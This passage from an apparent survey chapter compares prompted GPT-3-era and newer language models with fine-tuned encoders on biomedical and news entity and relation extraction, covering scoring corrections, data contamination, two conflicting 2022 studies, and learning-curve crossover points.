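In *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2023) asked crowdworkers to review outputs that exact matching had scored as wrong. They prompted GPT-3 with 12 examples on ADE, which links drugs to adverse effects, and on CoNLL04, which covers news. They also fine-tuned a 760-million-weight Flan-T5 on NYT, another news dataset.

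| Dataset and system | "False positives" judged correct | "False negatives" judged not to be misses |
|---|---|---|
| ADE, GPT-3 with 12 examples | 51.7% | 32.6% |
| CoNLL04, GPT-3 with 12 examples | 50.3% | 36.6% |
| NYT, Flan-T5 fine-tuned | 36.9% | 23.0% |

In one ADE text, a patient developed severe shortness of breath after a goserelin injection, and the doctors considered it a flare-up of the disease. The answer key links goserelin to "flare", GPT-3 linked it to "severe dyspnea", and the annotators accepted both. This is partly a matching problem, but giving credit for overlapping spans would not fix it because the two answers share no words. In *Jointly Extracting Interventions, Outcomes, and Findings from RCT Reports with LLMs* (2023), three doctors judged the outputs instead and gave the same verdict about 92% of the time, so human review can be consistent.

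After the re-check, Wadhwa and colleagues reported an F1 of 76.5 for GPT-3 on CoNLL04 and 82.7 on ADE, compared with 75.4 and 82.2 for the best earlier fine-tuned system. They concluded that GPT-3 performs about as well as fully supervised models. But only the language models' scores were corrected, and leads of 1.1 and 0.5 points could easily disappear if the earlier systems' errors were reviewed the same way.

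The effect can be large. In an invented example, the answer key has 100 relations and each system outputs 100. The prompted model gets 70 right and the fine-tuned model 76. Reviewers then accept half of the prompted model's 30 false positives as correct and stop counting a third of its 30 misses as errors, roughly the rates on ADE. The prompted model now has 85 true positives, 15 false positives and 20 false negatives.

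| | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against the original key | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Only the prompted model's errors re-checked | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Both systems' errors re-checked | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the last row, the fine-tuned model has the lower rates that Wadhwa and colleagues found for Flan-T5, 37% and 23%. Even at those rates, its six-point lead becomes a tie. The one-sided re-check would have put prompting seven points ahead.

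Re-checking only one system's errors biases any comparison with a system that did not get the same review. It matters less for the claim that a system is good enough, which only compares that system with a threshold. If the prompted model still loses after reviewers have stopped counting its excusable errors, the review strengthens the conclusion that the fine-tuned model is better.

Reviewing both systems' errors leaves some bias. Reviewers who see only the outputs that disagree with the answer key never catch an output that matches a mistake in it, so the review can raise scores but not lower them. Evaluators should also add any correct relation missing from the key, and every system that missed it should lose recall. They can handle this by pooling all the systems' outputs, having reviewers judge each disputed item once, and scoring every system against the corrected key.

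Reviewers may also judge more generously if they know which answer came from the model. In *PromptNER*, Ashok and Lipton (2023) took 100 sentences from five domains in which GPT-4's list of entities differed from the key, and showed annotators both lists without saying which was which. The annotators judged the key's list fully correct in 52% of cases and GPT-4's in 44%, so the key was better overall but wrong in nearly half of the disputed cases. In politics, the figures were 35% for the key and 60% for GPT-4. These results cover only disputed sentences and ignore entity types, so they don't show how often the whole key is wrong.

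Kasner and colleagues reviewed human annotations as well. Their tasks were harder to define than NER, such as marking the factual errors in a machine-written weather report. They judged 216 model annotations without seeing which model had produced them and found 49.5% correct. They then applied the same method to 108 annotations by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test, and found 45.3% correct. The model sample also included a propaganda-detection task that the human sample lacked, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. The model annotations they judged correct had only 24% character overlap with human annotations of the same category. When annotators miss this much, F1 against their labels is weak evidence of which system is better.

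Most extraction datasets have more reliable labels than that, but a few hundred disputed labels matter more the closer two systems' scores are.

### Test data in the training data

A corrected key is no help if the model has already seen the answers. Contamination means that test items or their labels were in the model's pretraining data. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, distinguish three kinds, which do different amounts of damage:

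- Guideline contamination means that the model has seen the annotation rules. This matters less for extraction when the prompt includes the rules anyway.
- Text contamination means that it has seen the unannotated texts. This usually does little harm in NER, as Ashok and Lipton argue, but Wikipedia is an exception, because its links often show where names begin and end.
- Annotation contamination means that it has seen the labels. If these include the test labels, the result is worthless. If they include only the training labels, comparisons with fine-tuned models that used the same labels are still valid, but the few-shot claim is not.

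Training labels that leak into pretraining data in effect add to the labelled examples available to a few-shot model. A model that saw the CoNLL-2003 training set in pretraining has had access to about 14,000 labelled sentences, even if its prompt contains five.

Sainz and colleagues showed that language models had seen CoNLL-2003 data in pretraining. They asked ChatGPT for the first instances of the training set in BIO format, and it output "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb" with the correct tag on every token, followed by the next lines of the file. The coding models WizardCoder and GitHub Copilot continued the file in the same way. People have uploaded the dataset to GitHub several times, and Sainz and colleagues report that all three models were trained on GitHub data.

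The demonstration proves that these models saw at least some of the training labels. It covers only the opening lines of the training set, which a model is more likely to memorise than the middle. It does not show that the models saw the test labels, or measure how much contamination raised any model's score. A model that fails to recite a dataset may still have trained on it.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether memorised labels explain the scores of their eight open models, which have 3 to 9 billion parameters. They used CoNLL-2003 and CleanCoNLL, a corrected version that researchers have to rebuild themselves with a script, so the finished dataset is unlikely to be in any pretraining data.

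In their first test, Zhan and colleagues prompted the models with five examples. On both datasets, the models scored far below their fine-tuned versions. If the models could recall the labels, they should have done well without fine-tuning. In the second test, Zhan and colleagues replaced the names of the four entity types with the letters A to D, retrained the models and tested them again. Average F1 changed by no more than 0.17 points on either dataset, with or without an explanation of the letters. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models do not rely on memorised pairs of entities and labels.

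The letter test is good evidence about the fine-tuned models it covered, but it supports less than the conclusion suggests. It rules out dependence on the label names but can't rule out memory of which words are entities. The models had trained on thousands of sentences with the new letters, so a model that had memorised "EU" as an organisation would only need to learn that organisations are now labelled A.

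CleanCoNLL has the same sentences as the original and most of the same labels, so memorising one would help with the other. Results for smaller models may not apply to much larger commercial models, which can memorise more. A more precise test would look only at the labels that CleanCoNLL changed. A prompted model that reproduced the original mistakes more often than chance would probably have seen the original labels.

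Researchers sometimes use a dataset's release date to argue that a model probably hasn't seen its labels. Ashok and Lipton considered leaked labels unlikely for two of their datasets because one appeared in December 2020 and the other in 2021, shortly before GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. That argument was reasonable for GPT-3.5, but it doesn't hold for current models, whose training data extends years later.

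Data from after a model's training cutoff gives firmer evidence. Wadhwa and colleagues collected 200 Reuters headlines from three days in June 2023, had people judge the relations the models extracted, and compared precision with the earlier CoNLL04 results. GPT-3's precision fell from 78.3 to 62.0, and their fine-tuned Flan-T5's fell from 81.2 to 74.7.

Contamination could explain GPT-3's larger fall. But headlines are shorter than the sentences in CoNLL04 and concern different events, and that change might hurt a model given 12 examples more than one trained on the full dataset. Wadhwa and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

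If test data is newly annotated, a model cannot have seen the labels in pretraining, or the texts either if those are also new. For one of their tasks, Kasner and colleagues downloaded fresh weather forecasts, phone specifications and football results, generated reports from them and had people annotate the reports.

A prompted model may score lower on new texts because the old test data was in its pretraining data, or because the new texts are harder. To check, evaluators can have people annotate old and new texts of the same kind under the same guidelines, then run a fine-tuned encoder on both. If the encoder scores about the same on both sets but the prompted model scores lower on the new one, contamination becomes the more likely explanation.

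Sainz and colleagues point out that companies may retrain their models on what users submit, so even a new test set can leak into the training data when someone evaluates a model on it. A hospital's own unpublished notes are a better test set than any public benchmark if the hospital runs the model on its own computers or has a contract that forbids the provider from training on them.

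## Two 2022 studies of GPT-3 with opposite conclusions

Two studies of GPT-3 on medical text, both published at EMNLP in December 2022, reached opposite conclusions. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues concluded that a team with 100 labels should fine-tune a small encoder. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that GPT-3, with one demonstration or none, matched or beat strong baselines, including some fine-tuned ones. Each team cited the other. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues called the difference surprising and left its cause to later work.

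The two teams used different models called GPT-3. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used the original davinci, which only continues a text. Agrawal and colleagues used text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and text-davinci-edit-001, which edits a text on request. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 4 January 2024 as davinci's shutdown date, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set the same date for the other two. Nobody can now rerun either study with its original models. GPT-4 has since scored higher on some of the same abstracts. The studies' designs still matter because researchers testing newer models face the same choices of baseline, scoring rule and test texts.

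### The same 100 labels for both sides

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used all eight NER and RE datasets in BLURB, a biomedical benchmark. Each of the five NER datasets has one entity type. Two cover diseases, two cover genes, and one covers chemicals. The three RE datasets cover whether and how two drugs interact (DDI), what a chemical does to a protein (ChemProt), and whether a gene and a disease are associated (GAD). For each dataset, they drew 100 labelled examples, gave the same 100 to every system, and repeated this with three different draws.

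They worked in the true few-shot setting, so they chose the final prompts and training settings by cross-validation on the 100 examples. For the encoders, they searched 240 combinations of learning rate, batch size, stopping point and two other settings. For GPT-3, they compared eight prompts per dataset, with up to ten demonstrations for NER and five for RE.

They also gave GPT-3 three kinds of help:

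- For every test sentence, software retrieved the most similar of the 100 examples as demonstrations.
- In NER, a logit bias steered GPT-3 towards tokens from the input sentence.
- In RE, contextual calibration corrected for labels that the demonstrations had made too likely.

Calibration works by running the prompt a second time with "N/A" in place of the sentence and the two entities. Any preference the model then shows for a label must come from the prompt, so the software divides it out:

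$$\hat{p}(y) \propto \frac{p(y \mid \text{prompt with the real sentence})}{p(y \mid \text{prompt with N/A})}$$

Suppose the model gives "effect" a probability of 0.5 and "none" 0.1 when the input is N/A, and 0.5 and 0.2 when the input is a real sentence. Dividing each label's second probability by its first gives 1 for "effect" and 2 for "none", so the calibrated answer is "none", although the raw answer would have been "effect".

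Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues measured how much each aid helped, using 250 validation examples from one dataset per task. Without the logit bias, F1 on diseases fell from 46.3 to 42.6. Precision rose from 42.5 to 66.7, because software discards any name that is not in the sentence, but recall fell from 50.9 to 31.3. On drug interactions, replacing retrieved demonstrations with random ones lowered F1 from 26.1 to 18.6, and removing calibration lowered it to 23.6. A plain prompt would therefore have done worse, and the GPT-3 baseline was built with care.

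The encoders still won. The scores are F1, averaged over the three draws:

| Dataset | PubMedBERT-base | BioBERT-large | RoBERTa-large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR (diseases) | 67.4 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 43.6 |
| BC5CDR (chemicals) | 87.3 | 86.0 | 84.6 | 73.0 |
| NCBI (diseases) | 68.0 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| JNLPBA (genes) | 61.9 | 64.6 | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| BC2GM (genes) | 56.5 | 56.2 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
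| **NER average** | 68.2 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 51.5 |
| DDI (drug interactions) | 31.8 | 28.2 | 38.4 | 16.1 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins) | 27.7 | 28.7 | 33.4 | 25.9 |
| GAD (genes and diseases) | 60.2 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 66.0 |
| **RE average** | 39.9 | 41.5 | 47.4 | 36.0 |

On NER, GPT-3 trailed by 16 to 17 points, mainly because it missed entities. Its recall averaged 49.7, compared with about 70 for the encoders. The standard deviation of its average across the three draws was only 1.3 points, so the choice of labeled examples cannot explain the gap.

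The RE results are closer and harder to interpret. On GAD, GPT-3 beat PubMedBERT and came near BioBERT, but GAD is a yes-or-no task and GPT-3 mostly answered yes. It found 92.3% of the associations, with a precision of 51.4%. If about half of the pairs are associated, a program that always answered yes would have an F1 of about 67. On DDI, nine out of ten interactions that GPT-3 reported were wrong, and even the best encoder had a precision of only 25.5%.

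Part of the trouble on DDI comes from the training examples. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave every system the same balanced sets, with about 20 examples of each of the five DDI labels, but kept the original mix in the test set, where most drug pairs do not interact. Interactions were therefore far more common in the examples than in the test set. The comparison is fair because the systems had the same examples, but "100 labels" understates the annotation work. Annotators labelling drug pairs in the order they appear would have to read many more than 100 to find 20 of each rare type.

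With 200 and 500 labels, both methods improved at a similar rate on diseases, but GPT-3 fell further behind on drug interactions. To save money, the researchers reused the GPT-3 prompt they had chosen with 100 labels, but tuned the encoders again at each size. They expected 10 labels to favour GPT-3, but left that case out because they thought a serious practitioner would annotate 100 if it brought a clear gain.

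### Sentences with no disease in them

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues removed the BC5CDR sentences that mention no disease, up to half of the total, and ran GPT-3 and RoBERTa-large again to measure how much these null inputs lowered performance.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, all sentences | 57.9 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| GPT-3, only sentences with a disease | 60.3 | 59.3 | 59.8 |
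| RoBERTa-large, all sentences | 66.9 | 68.7 | 67.7 |
| RoBERTa-large, only sentences with a disease | 68.0 | 72.9 | 70.4 |

The gap between the two models shrank from 24.1 points to 10.6, so null sentences account for more than half of it. Almost all of GPT-3's gain is in recall, which rose from 35.0 to 59.3. Removing null sentences from the test set can't raise recall, because they name no disease for the model to miss. It can only remove false positives. The rise in recall must therefore come from the demonstrations. When some of them had an empty answer, GPT-3 left the answer empty too often, even for sentences that did name a disease.

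To test this directly in a second experiment, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues gave GPT-3 two fixed demonstrations, one with a disease and one without, and measured the probability of an empty answer. They then added another demonstration without a disease.

| Test sentences | Probability of an empty answer, two demonstrations | With one more empty demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| No disease | 19.4% | 49.1% |
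| At least one disease | 15.8% | 40.9% |

GPT-3 gave empty answers about two and a half times as often, both for sentences that mentioned diseases and for sentences that didn't. A model that had learned to list diseases only when a sentence contained them would have given more empty answers only for the second group. GPT-3 had learned that empty answers were common but not when they were correct. The researchers think an encoder avoids this problem because it tags each token and never has to decide whether the whole sentence should get an answer.

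In relation extraction, GPT-3 made the opposite mistake and rarely predicted "none". To see why, the researchers deleted short runs of words from a sentence and recorded how the prediction changed. One sentence lists, in parentheses, examples of drugs that strongly inhibit the same liver enzyme and are expected to behave similarly. The listed drugs do not interact. RoBERTa answered correctly, relying on the words that open the list. GPT-3 reported an interaction based on the phrase "expected to behave similarly", which has no bearing on whether two drugs in the list interact. For pairs that do interact, a single phrase such as "anorectic effect" is often enough to identify the interaction, and both models used such phrases. Recognising that there is no relation more often requires reading the structure of the sentence.

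These are a few hand-picked sentences, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues could not tell whether the weakness was general or specific to biomedical text. Later work outside medicine suggests that it is general. *GPT-RE* (2023) compares a general dataset in which 17% of entity pairs have no relation with a scientific one in which 90% have none, and GPT-3's performance fell far more on the second. Retrieving demonstrations with a model fine-tuned for relation extraction reduced the problem, but this requires fine-tuning, and GPT-3 still did worse than fine-tuned models on pairs labeled as having no relation. The researchers' explanation is that many of these pairs do have a relation, but one the schema doesn't include.

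Newer models still make this error. *Hallucination-Resistant Relation Extraction via Dependency-Aware Sentence Simplification and Two-tiered Hierarchical Refinement* (2025) reports that a later language model was fairly accurate on related entity pairs but often asserted relations between unrelated ones. In NER, the error has reversed since davinci. Zhang and colleagues found that models of every size they tried tagged capitalised phrases such as "Table 1" or "The University" as entities, and added a separate step to remove them.

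### Five tasks on clinical text

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to spare hospitals from annotating any data. In Gordon (2022), *Large language models help decipher clinical notes*, senior researcher David Sontag describes the hope that "you can build each model with a few minutes of work" instead of labelling data for every task.

The usage agreements of most clinical datasets forbid sending notes to a company such as OpenAI, so the team used CASI, a public set of anonymised snippets from four hospitals in Minnesota. They annotated 105 snippets for each of three new tasks and used existing annotations for two others. They wrote the prompts by hand, using five labelled examples per task as a guide. The table below splits the new task of identifying whether a drug is active into two steps, and omits drug attributes, which are covered later.

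| Task | GPT-3 | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Expand an abbreviation | accuracy 0.86, no demonstrations | 0.71, a model pretrained on hospital notes, with no labels |
| Mark the words for a trial's interventions | F1 0.61, no demonstrations | 0.69, PubMedBERT fine-tuned on 4,800 abstracts |
| Find what a pronoun refers to | recall 0.75, precision 0.77, one demonstration | 0.73 and 0.60, a model trained on three non-clinical datasets |
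| List the drugs in a note | recall 0.90, precision 0.92, one demonstration | 0.73 and 0.67, a general biomedical tagger linked to a medical dictionary |
| Classify each drug as active, discontinued or neither | accuracy 0.89, one demonstration | 0.86, T-Few fine-tuned on 20 snippets |

Adding a demonstration to the prompt shortened the resolver, the code that turned GPT-3's answers about pronouns into records, from 50 lines to one. GPT-3 sometimes answered that the sentence was unclear when it had no demonstration, but with one it mostly quoted a phrase from the note, and precision rose from 0.58 to 0.77. A demonstration with a deliberately wrong answer worked just as well (0.78), so GPT-3 was learning the answer format from the demonstration, not how to resolve pronouns.

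The drug classification task shows a limit to this. When the one demonstration contained no drug of the class "neither", GPT-3 seldom predicted that class, and its macro-F1 was 0.62. With all three classes in the demonstration, macro-F1 rose to 0.71. Shuffling the labels so that some were wrong lowered it to 0.66, still above T-Few's 0.57.

Agrawal and colleagues also had trouble with the null class. They first asked for active drugs and discontinued drugs in two separate prompts, each with the words "if any". When a note had two active drugs and no discontinued ones, GPT-3 tended to return the active drugs for the second prompt anyway. They solved this by asking for all the drugs at once, each with its status, so that the correct answer was almost never an empty list. This was a sensible fix, but it means that their scores do not measure how GPT-3 handles texts with nothing to extract. Their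 choice of snippets had the same effect, because they searched the notes for terms such as "switch" and "side effect" to get interesting cases, and the 105 snippets they annotated mention 340 drugs.

### Naming the arms of a trial

The trial task produced the most striking reversal in the study. Researchers who review medical evidence need to know the arms of each trial, the groups that received different treatments. Nye, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *A Corpus with Multi-Level Annotations of Patients, Interventions and Outcomes*, had people mark the words that describe the interventions in about 5,000 abstracts. Tagging those words is a proxy for identifying the arms, since a reader still has to work out which phrases describe the same arm.

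Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-3 an abstract and the instruction "Create a bulleted list of the arms in this trial." A program called a resolver then found the list's words in the abstract and labelled them as part of an intervention, so that the answer could be scored against the words annotators had marked. On 187 test abstracts, GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.61 and the fine-tuned PubMedBERT had 0.69.

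One abstract described a trial that compared inhaled fluticasone, an asthma drug, with a placebo. GPT-3 listed exactly those two arms but scored only 0.70. It lost points for including the word "inhaled", which the annotators had left out because the schema excludes the route by which patients take a drug. It also lost points because the annotators had marked "placebo-controlled", which the resolver missed.

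Two of the researchers then listed the arms of 20 test abstracts by hand and agreed on all of them. They counted a system's answer as correct if it had the right number of arms and identified what distinguished each one. GPT-3 got 17 right (0.85) and PubMedBERT got 7 (0.35).

PubMedBERT marks words and does not output arms, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed ideal post-processing in its favour. They assumed that software could split one marked phrase covering three doses of a clove solution into three arms, and merge five phrases marked for two arms. PubMedBERT still failed on 13 abstracts. In four of them it missed the control group, and in two others it counted a procedure given to every patient as a separate arm.

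The sample is only 20 abstracts, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-3 was right on every abstract that PubMedBERT got right, and on ten more. If the two systems were equally good, one of them would be right on all ten abstracts where they differed only about once in 500 tries. The size of the gap is much less certain. The 95% interval for accuracy is roughly 0.64 to 0.95 for GPT-3 and 0.18 to 0.57 for PubMedBERT.

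The labels on the encoder's 4,800 training abstracts were also noisy. Nye and colleagues had crowdworkers label the training abstracts and experts with medical training label the test set. They used a statistical model to merge the crowdworkers' answers, and the merged labels for interventions scored an F1 of 0.68 against the experts' labels. PubMedBERT's 0.69 is about what a model would get by reproducing the merged labels perfectly, though the two figures come from slightly different versions of the test set. The experts did not fully agree with each other either. Their kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.69 for the intervention phrases and 0.59 for the finer labels inside them.

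The arm result therefore shows that a model trained to mark words is poor at listing arms, even with generous help, but not that fine-tuning is a poor method for the task. A fair comparison would need a model fine-tuned to write out the arms, and nobody had 4,800 lists of arms to train it on.

### A baseline trained on ten notes

For the last task, Agrawal and colleagues asked GPT-3 to extract each drug with its dosage, route, frequency, duration and reason. They scored the answers word by word, by whole phrases with exact boundaries, and by whether each attribute was attached to the right drug. The table lists F1 scores for one-shot GPT-3 first and fine-tuned PubMedBERT second.

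| | Words | Whole phrases | Attached to the right drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug name | 0.85 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.73 | – |
| Dosage | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.67 |
| Route | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 |
| Frequency | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.60 / 0.36 |
| Reason | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 0.34 / 0.19 |
| Duration | 0.52 / 0.57 | 0.25 / 0.30 | 0.16 / 0.21 |

GPT-3 scored higher in 11 of the 17 comparisons, the same in one and lower in five. Several margins are too small to matter because the test set has only 313 drugs and 533 attributes, and annotators often disagree about reasons and durations.

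The baseline had trained on ten notes, mentioning 154 drugs, from the 2009 i2b2 challenge. Many more annotated notes existed. Halgrim, Xia and colleagues (2011), in *A cascade of classifiers for extracting medication information from discharge summaries*, list 17 annotated notes from the organisers, 145 from a team at the University of Sydney and 251 in the test set. Doan, Collier and colleagues (2012), in *Recognition of medication information from discharge summaries using ensembles of classifiers*, report that the two machine-learning systems in the challenge's top ten had trained on 145 and 147 notes.

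The extra notes make a large difference. Halgrim and colleagues trained a simple, non-neural statistical classifier on the 145 Sydney notes. It scored 93.2 for frequency on the challenge's test set under exact matching. PubMedBERT, with ten notes, scored 41 for frequency on the Minnesota snippets.

Only part of that gap can come from the number of notes. Halgrim and colleagues trained and tested on notes from the same collection, while Agrawal and colleagues tested their baseline on notes from other hospitals, and models trained at one hospital often do poorly at another. The schemas also differ slightly, since Agrawal and colleagues allowed an attribute to consist of several separate phrases. PubMedBERT's score for frequency is 0.76 when measured on words but 0.41 on whole phrases, so it often found the right words but marked different phrase boundaries from the annotators. Unlike the baseline,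 GPT-3 was given a demonstration annotated under the test schema.

Testing a baseline on notes from new hospitals is realistic for a hospital with no labels of its own, which could either train on ten i2b2 notes or write a prompt. The test is of little use to a hospital that could annotate 50 of its own notes. Agrawal and colleagues could have simulated that case by training on half of their snippets, but this would have made their small test set even smaller.

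### A small model trained on GPT-3's answers

GPT-3's ability to expand abbreviations was of little direct use to a hospital that may not send its notes to OpenAI. Agrawal and colleagues got round this with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers:

1. GPT-3 expanded the abbreviations in the public CASI snippets. For "CTA" in an examination of the lungs, for example, it wrote "clear to auscultation".
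2. The resolver matched each answer to the closest option in a list of known expansions, and the researchers dropped the 3% of cases with hardly any overlap.
3. A statistical filter kept the 75% of the remaining labels that looked most reliable.
4. The researchers fine-tuned PubMedBERT on those labels.

The small model did better than GPT-3, with an accuracy of 0.90 against 0.86 and a macro-F1 of 0.76 against 0.69. A likely reason is that GPT-3's errors were partly random, so a model trained on thousands of its answers learned the pattern and not the individual mistakes. The researchers then ran the small model on 8,912 examples from MIMIC, a set of intensive-care notes that they were not allowed to send to GPT-3. It had an accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for a model that other researchers had pretrained on MIMIC, and the two tied on macro-F1 at 0.69.

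The small model was trained without human labels, but choosing among known expansions is much easier than extraction, because the list of options already contains the right answer and there is no span to find and no null class. Always choosing the most common expansion for each abbreviation gives 0.79 accuracy on CASI, though only 0.28 macro-F1. The snippets are public, so they could also have been in GPT-3's training data. To check, the researchers tested GPT-3 on 50 abbreviations that the CASI annotators had never labelled. It expanded 47 correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that these abbreviations were easier.

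### Where the two designs differ

| | Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 version | davinci | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-edit-001 |
| Labels behind each prompt | 100 | about 5 |
| Baseline's training data | the same 100 labels | from nothing to 4,800 abstracts, often from another source |
| Output | names found in the sentence; one label per pair of entities | lists of arms, or of drugs with their attributes |
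| Scoring | whole entities; micro-F1 for relations | words, phrases, exact strings or human judgement |
| Texts with nothing to extract | up to half of the sentences on diseases; most DDI pairs | few, by design |
| Test set | up to 1,000 examples per dataset | 20 to 187 texts per task, and 18,164 for abbreviations |

The choice of baselines explains much of the disagreement. Only two of Agrawal and colleagues' comparisons included a model fine-tuned on labels from the same source as the test texts. In the first, marking intervention words, the encoder was trained on 4,800 abstracts and beat GPT-3, as the encoders did in the other study. In the second, classifying drugs, T-Few was trained on 20 snippets and came close to GPT-3. GPT-3's largest wins were over a dictionary-based tagger, models trained on other kinds of text, and an encoder trained on ten notes from another source.

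Null inputs, which contain nothing to extract, explain another part of the disagreement. Removing them closed more than half of GPT-3's gap with the fine-tuned models on diseases, and the clinical tasks had few of them. The output format matters too, because it determines how often there is nothing to extract. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues asked about one pair of drugs at a time, so the correct answer was usually "none". Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-3 write each drug with its attributes, so it was never asked about two unrelated entities.

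On the trial task, the result depended on the scoring rule, since the same GPT-3 outputs scored below the fine-tuned model when graded by word and above it when graded by trial arm. Strict matching probably lowered GPT-3's scores on the biomedical datasets too, but Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues did not have anyone read the rejected answers, so the size of the effect is unknown. When Wadhwa and colleagues read GPT-3's answers on a news dataset, they found relations outside the schema that were close to the right one, such as "shoot" where the schema has "kill".

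The effects of the other differences between the studies cannot be separated. Neither team ran the other's version of GPT-3. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, and up to about a thousand of its training examples involved extraction, so it may have been better at these tasks than davinci. Running both versions on one of the eight datasets would have settled this in 2022, but that is no longer possible.

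The type of text is also confounded with the other differences between the studies. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suspected a performance gap between clinical and biomedical text. But the trial abstracts are biomedical, and GPT-3 did well at identifying the trial arms in them and less well at labeling individual words, so the type of text cannot fully explain the results.

Test-set size affects how reliable each number is, though it does not explain the disagreement. A gap of 16 points on thousands of sentences, repeated over three draws, is reliable, but a gap of 0.05 on the durations in about a hundred snippets is not.

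### Which of the four claims each study supports

Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tested the equal-labels claim, $P(n) \ge F(n)$, at $n = 100$, and it failed for this version of GPT-3. The model scored below every fine-tuned encoder on all five NER datasets. On the three RE datasets, it scored below the best encoder but not always below the others. The full-data claim also fails, because the same encoders score even higher with the full training sets.

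Agrawal and colleagues' evidence on equal labels comes from classifying drugs, where GPT-3 with about five labels did slightly better than T-Few with 20. This supports the claim for very small numbers of labels, but only for classification, not for the harder step of finding the drugs. Both systems were told, or nearly told, which drugs to classify, since the researchers scored only the 241 of 340 drugs that every version of GPT-3 had found. The result is also consistent with the other study, whose researchers expected GPT-3 to have the advantage at ten labels.

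The full-data claim fails by a modest margin on marking intervention words, where $P(5) = 0.61$ and $F(4{,}800) = 0.69$. Prompting scored higher on arms, but the fine-tuned model had never trained on arms, so its score of 0.35 does not measure $F(N)$ for that task. The drug attribute results do not fit any of the four inequalities. They show that a prompt can beat an encoder trained on a little data from another hospital, which is a weaker claim but useful to many hospitals.

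Distillation is evidence for the modest form of the labeller claim. The small model outperformed the prompted one, $S(n, m) > P(n)$, without human labels for training. Agrawal and colleagues did not fine-tune the same model on CASI's human labels, so they could not say whether GPT-3's labels were as good, as $S(n, m) \ge F(N)$ requires.

Neither team set a threshold $\tau$, so neither tested whether GPT-3 was good enough for a stated use. It came closest to being good enough when listing drugs, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.92. That might be acceptable for counting how many patients take a common drug, but probably not for warning doctors about dangerous combinations, since one drug in ten would be missing.

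## How many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting

The two GPT-3 studies can both be right if prompting works better with few labels and fine-tuning works better with many. A team with a fixed annotation budget then needs to know how many labels fine-tuning takes to overtake prompting, which researchers can find only by measuring both methods at several label counts.

### Learning curves and the crossover point

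A learning curve plots a system's test score against the number of labelled examples behind it. With $F(n)$ and $P(n)$ as before, the crossover point is the smallest number of labels at which the fine-tuned model scores higher:

$$n^* = \min\{\, n : F(n) > P(n) \,\}$$

If the curves cross only once, prompting scores higher until there are $n^*$ labels, and fine-tuning scores higher after that. An experiment often gives only a bound on $n^*$. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found fine-tuned encoders ahead on NER at the smallest size they tested, 100 sentences, so $n^*$ for the 2022 davinci model was at most 100. If prompting still leads when the whole dataset is used for fine-tuning, $n^*$ is larger than the dataset.

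A prompted model's curve starts high because pretraining has supplied most of the knowledge. A large model told to list the drugs in a sentence can find "lisinopril" without any demonstration. An encoder's new output layer starts with random weights, so $F(0)$ is close to zero, and it has to learn the whole schema from the labels.

Few-shot prompting improves little after the first few demonstrations, which are enough to show the output format and the most common annotation conventions. The remaining mistakes involve cases that a handful of examples can't cover. If the prompt stays at ten demonstrations, extra labels only give the retriever more examples to choose from. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights on every labelled token, so its performance keeps improving for longer as labels are added.

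### Five biomedical datasets with all their labels

Ye and Mitchell (2026) compared both methods on five datasets in *Where do LLMs currently stand on biomedical NER*. They fine-tuned three encoders with biomedical pretraining (BioBERT, PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT) and ModernBERT, a general-purpose encoder from 2024. They prompted GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 24 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1). Each prompt contained 1, 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations retrieved from the training set for their similarity to the test text, so both methods could draw on the full training set. The table shows F1.

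| Dataset | Training texts | Best biomedical encoder | ModernBERT | Best prompted model | Mistral, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease (abstracts) | 592 | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.745 (GPT-4o) | 0.869 |
| BC5CDR (abstracts) | 500 | 0.940 | 0.909 | 0.770 (Mistral) | 0.868 |
| MedMentions (abstracts, 21 types) | 2,635 | 0.639 | 0.594 | 0.509 (Mistral) | 0.583 |
| MT-Samples (discharge summaries) | 602 | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.680 (Mistral) | 0.812 |
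| VAERS (drug safety reports) | 603 | 0.697 | 0.523 | 0.599 (GPT-4o) | 0.688 |

The best encoder led the best prompted model by 10 to 17 points on every dataset, even though each prompted result is the highest of up to 20 scores. Fine-tuning Mistral raised its F1 by 7 to 15 points over prompting it with ten demonstrations. The model and the available labels were the same in both cases, so the gain comes from the method. Fine-tuned Mistral beat the best encoder only on MT-Samples.

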